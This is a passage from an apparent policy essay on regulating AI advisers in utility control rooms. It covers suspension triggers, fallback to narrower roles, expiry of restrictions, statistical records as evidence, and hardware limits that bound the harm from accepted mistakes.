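Live advice should be suspended if operators fail the quarterly test, the adviser's error rate rises above the level measured in shadow operation, an accepted recommendation causes serious harm, or the vendor reports a fault that could produce dangerous advice. A failed test concerns one control room, but a fault in the model affects every utility that uses that version, so the regulator needs a list of which utilities use each version.

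Suspending an adviser is also risky, because operators who have used it for years may be out of practice at working without it. The utility should move the adviser back to a narrower role, such as finding prepared plans, and add staff until operators have had simulator practice without it. NUREG-0711 calls for plants to track human performance and correct a decline before it compromises safety, though the NRC does not expect them to repeat a full validation periodically.

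The rule also has to state what happens if the regulator never sets a bound. Without an expiry date, inaction would make a temporary restriction permanent. An automatic expiry puts pressure on the regulator, but it also gives vendors a reason to obstruct the standard and wait for the restriction to lapse. Such deadlines can slip, as happened with the EU's AI Act.

A reasonable arrangement would give the regulator 18 months to set a bound. If it had not done so by then, the restriction would lapse for advice that operators have an hour or more to check. For emergency advice, the regulator could renew the restriction once, for a year, if it published its reasons and had paid for trials already under way. Time would not count while a vendor refused to supply its adviser for testing. If the regulator did set a bound and no control room met it, the restriction would continue, because that would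 be evidence that vetting was not good enough.

### When other proof should count

An extremely accurate adviser can be worth using even if operators accept all its mistakes. On the earlier assumptions, with each accepted mistake counted as five errors, this holds when the adviser's error rate is below about 0.54%. To show a rate below 0.5%, a utility would need 598 graded recommendations with no mistakes, which would take about ten months at two decisions a day. One mistake would raise the required number to nearly 950.

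Such a record should replace proof of vetting only for the conditions in which the adviser was tested. If 20 of the 598 decisions came from storms, the lack of errors in those 20 shows only that the error rate in storms is below about 14%. The record also isn't evidence of how the adviser would perform against an attacker. A regulator could accept it for routine switching with independently confirmed data, while still requiring proof of vetting for emergencies.

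Engineered limits should count toward lifting the restriction if they reduce the harm done when an operator accepts a mistake from the adviser. For an adviser that is wrong 5% of the time, reducing that harm from five times that of an ordinary error to the same level raises the break-even miss rate from 10% to 53%. The utility should demonstrate that the limit works by giving the equipment the worst instruction the adviser could recommend, with the limit running on hardware that neither the adviser nor the operator's screen can alter.

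The NRC's staff guidance for advanced reactors, *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, similarly concentrates reviews on the human actions that matter most for safety. A water works whose pump cannot deliver a dangerous dose, and whose staff test the water by hand, might need only the short local test. Nothing comparable limits the harm from a wrong busbar recommendation, so a utility that wanted to use the recommendation within four minutes would still need the full trial.
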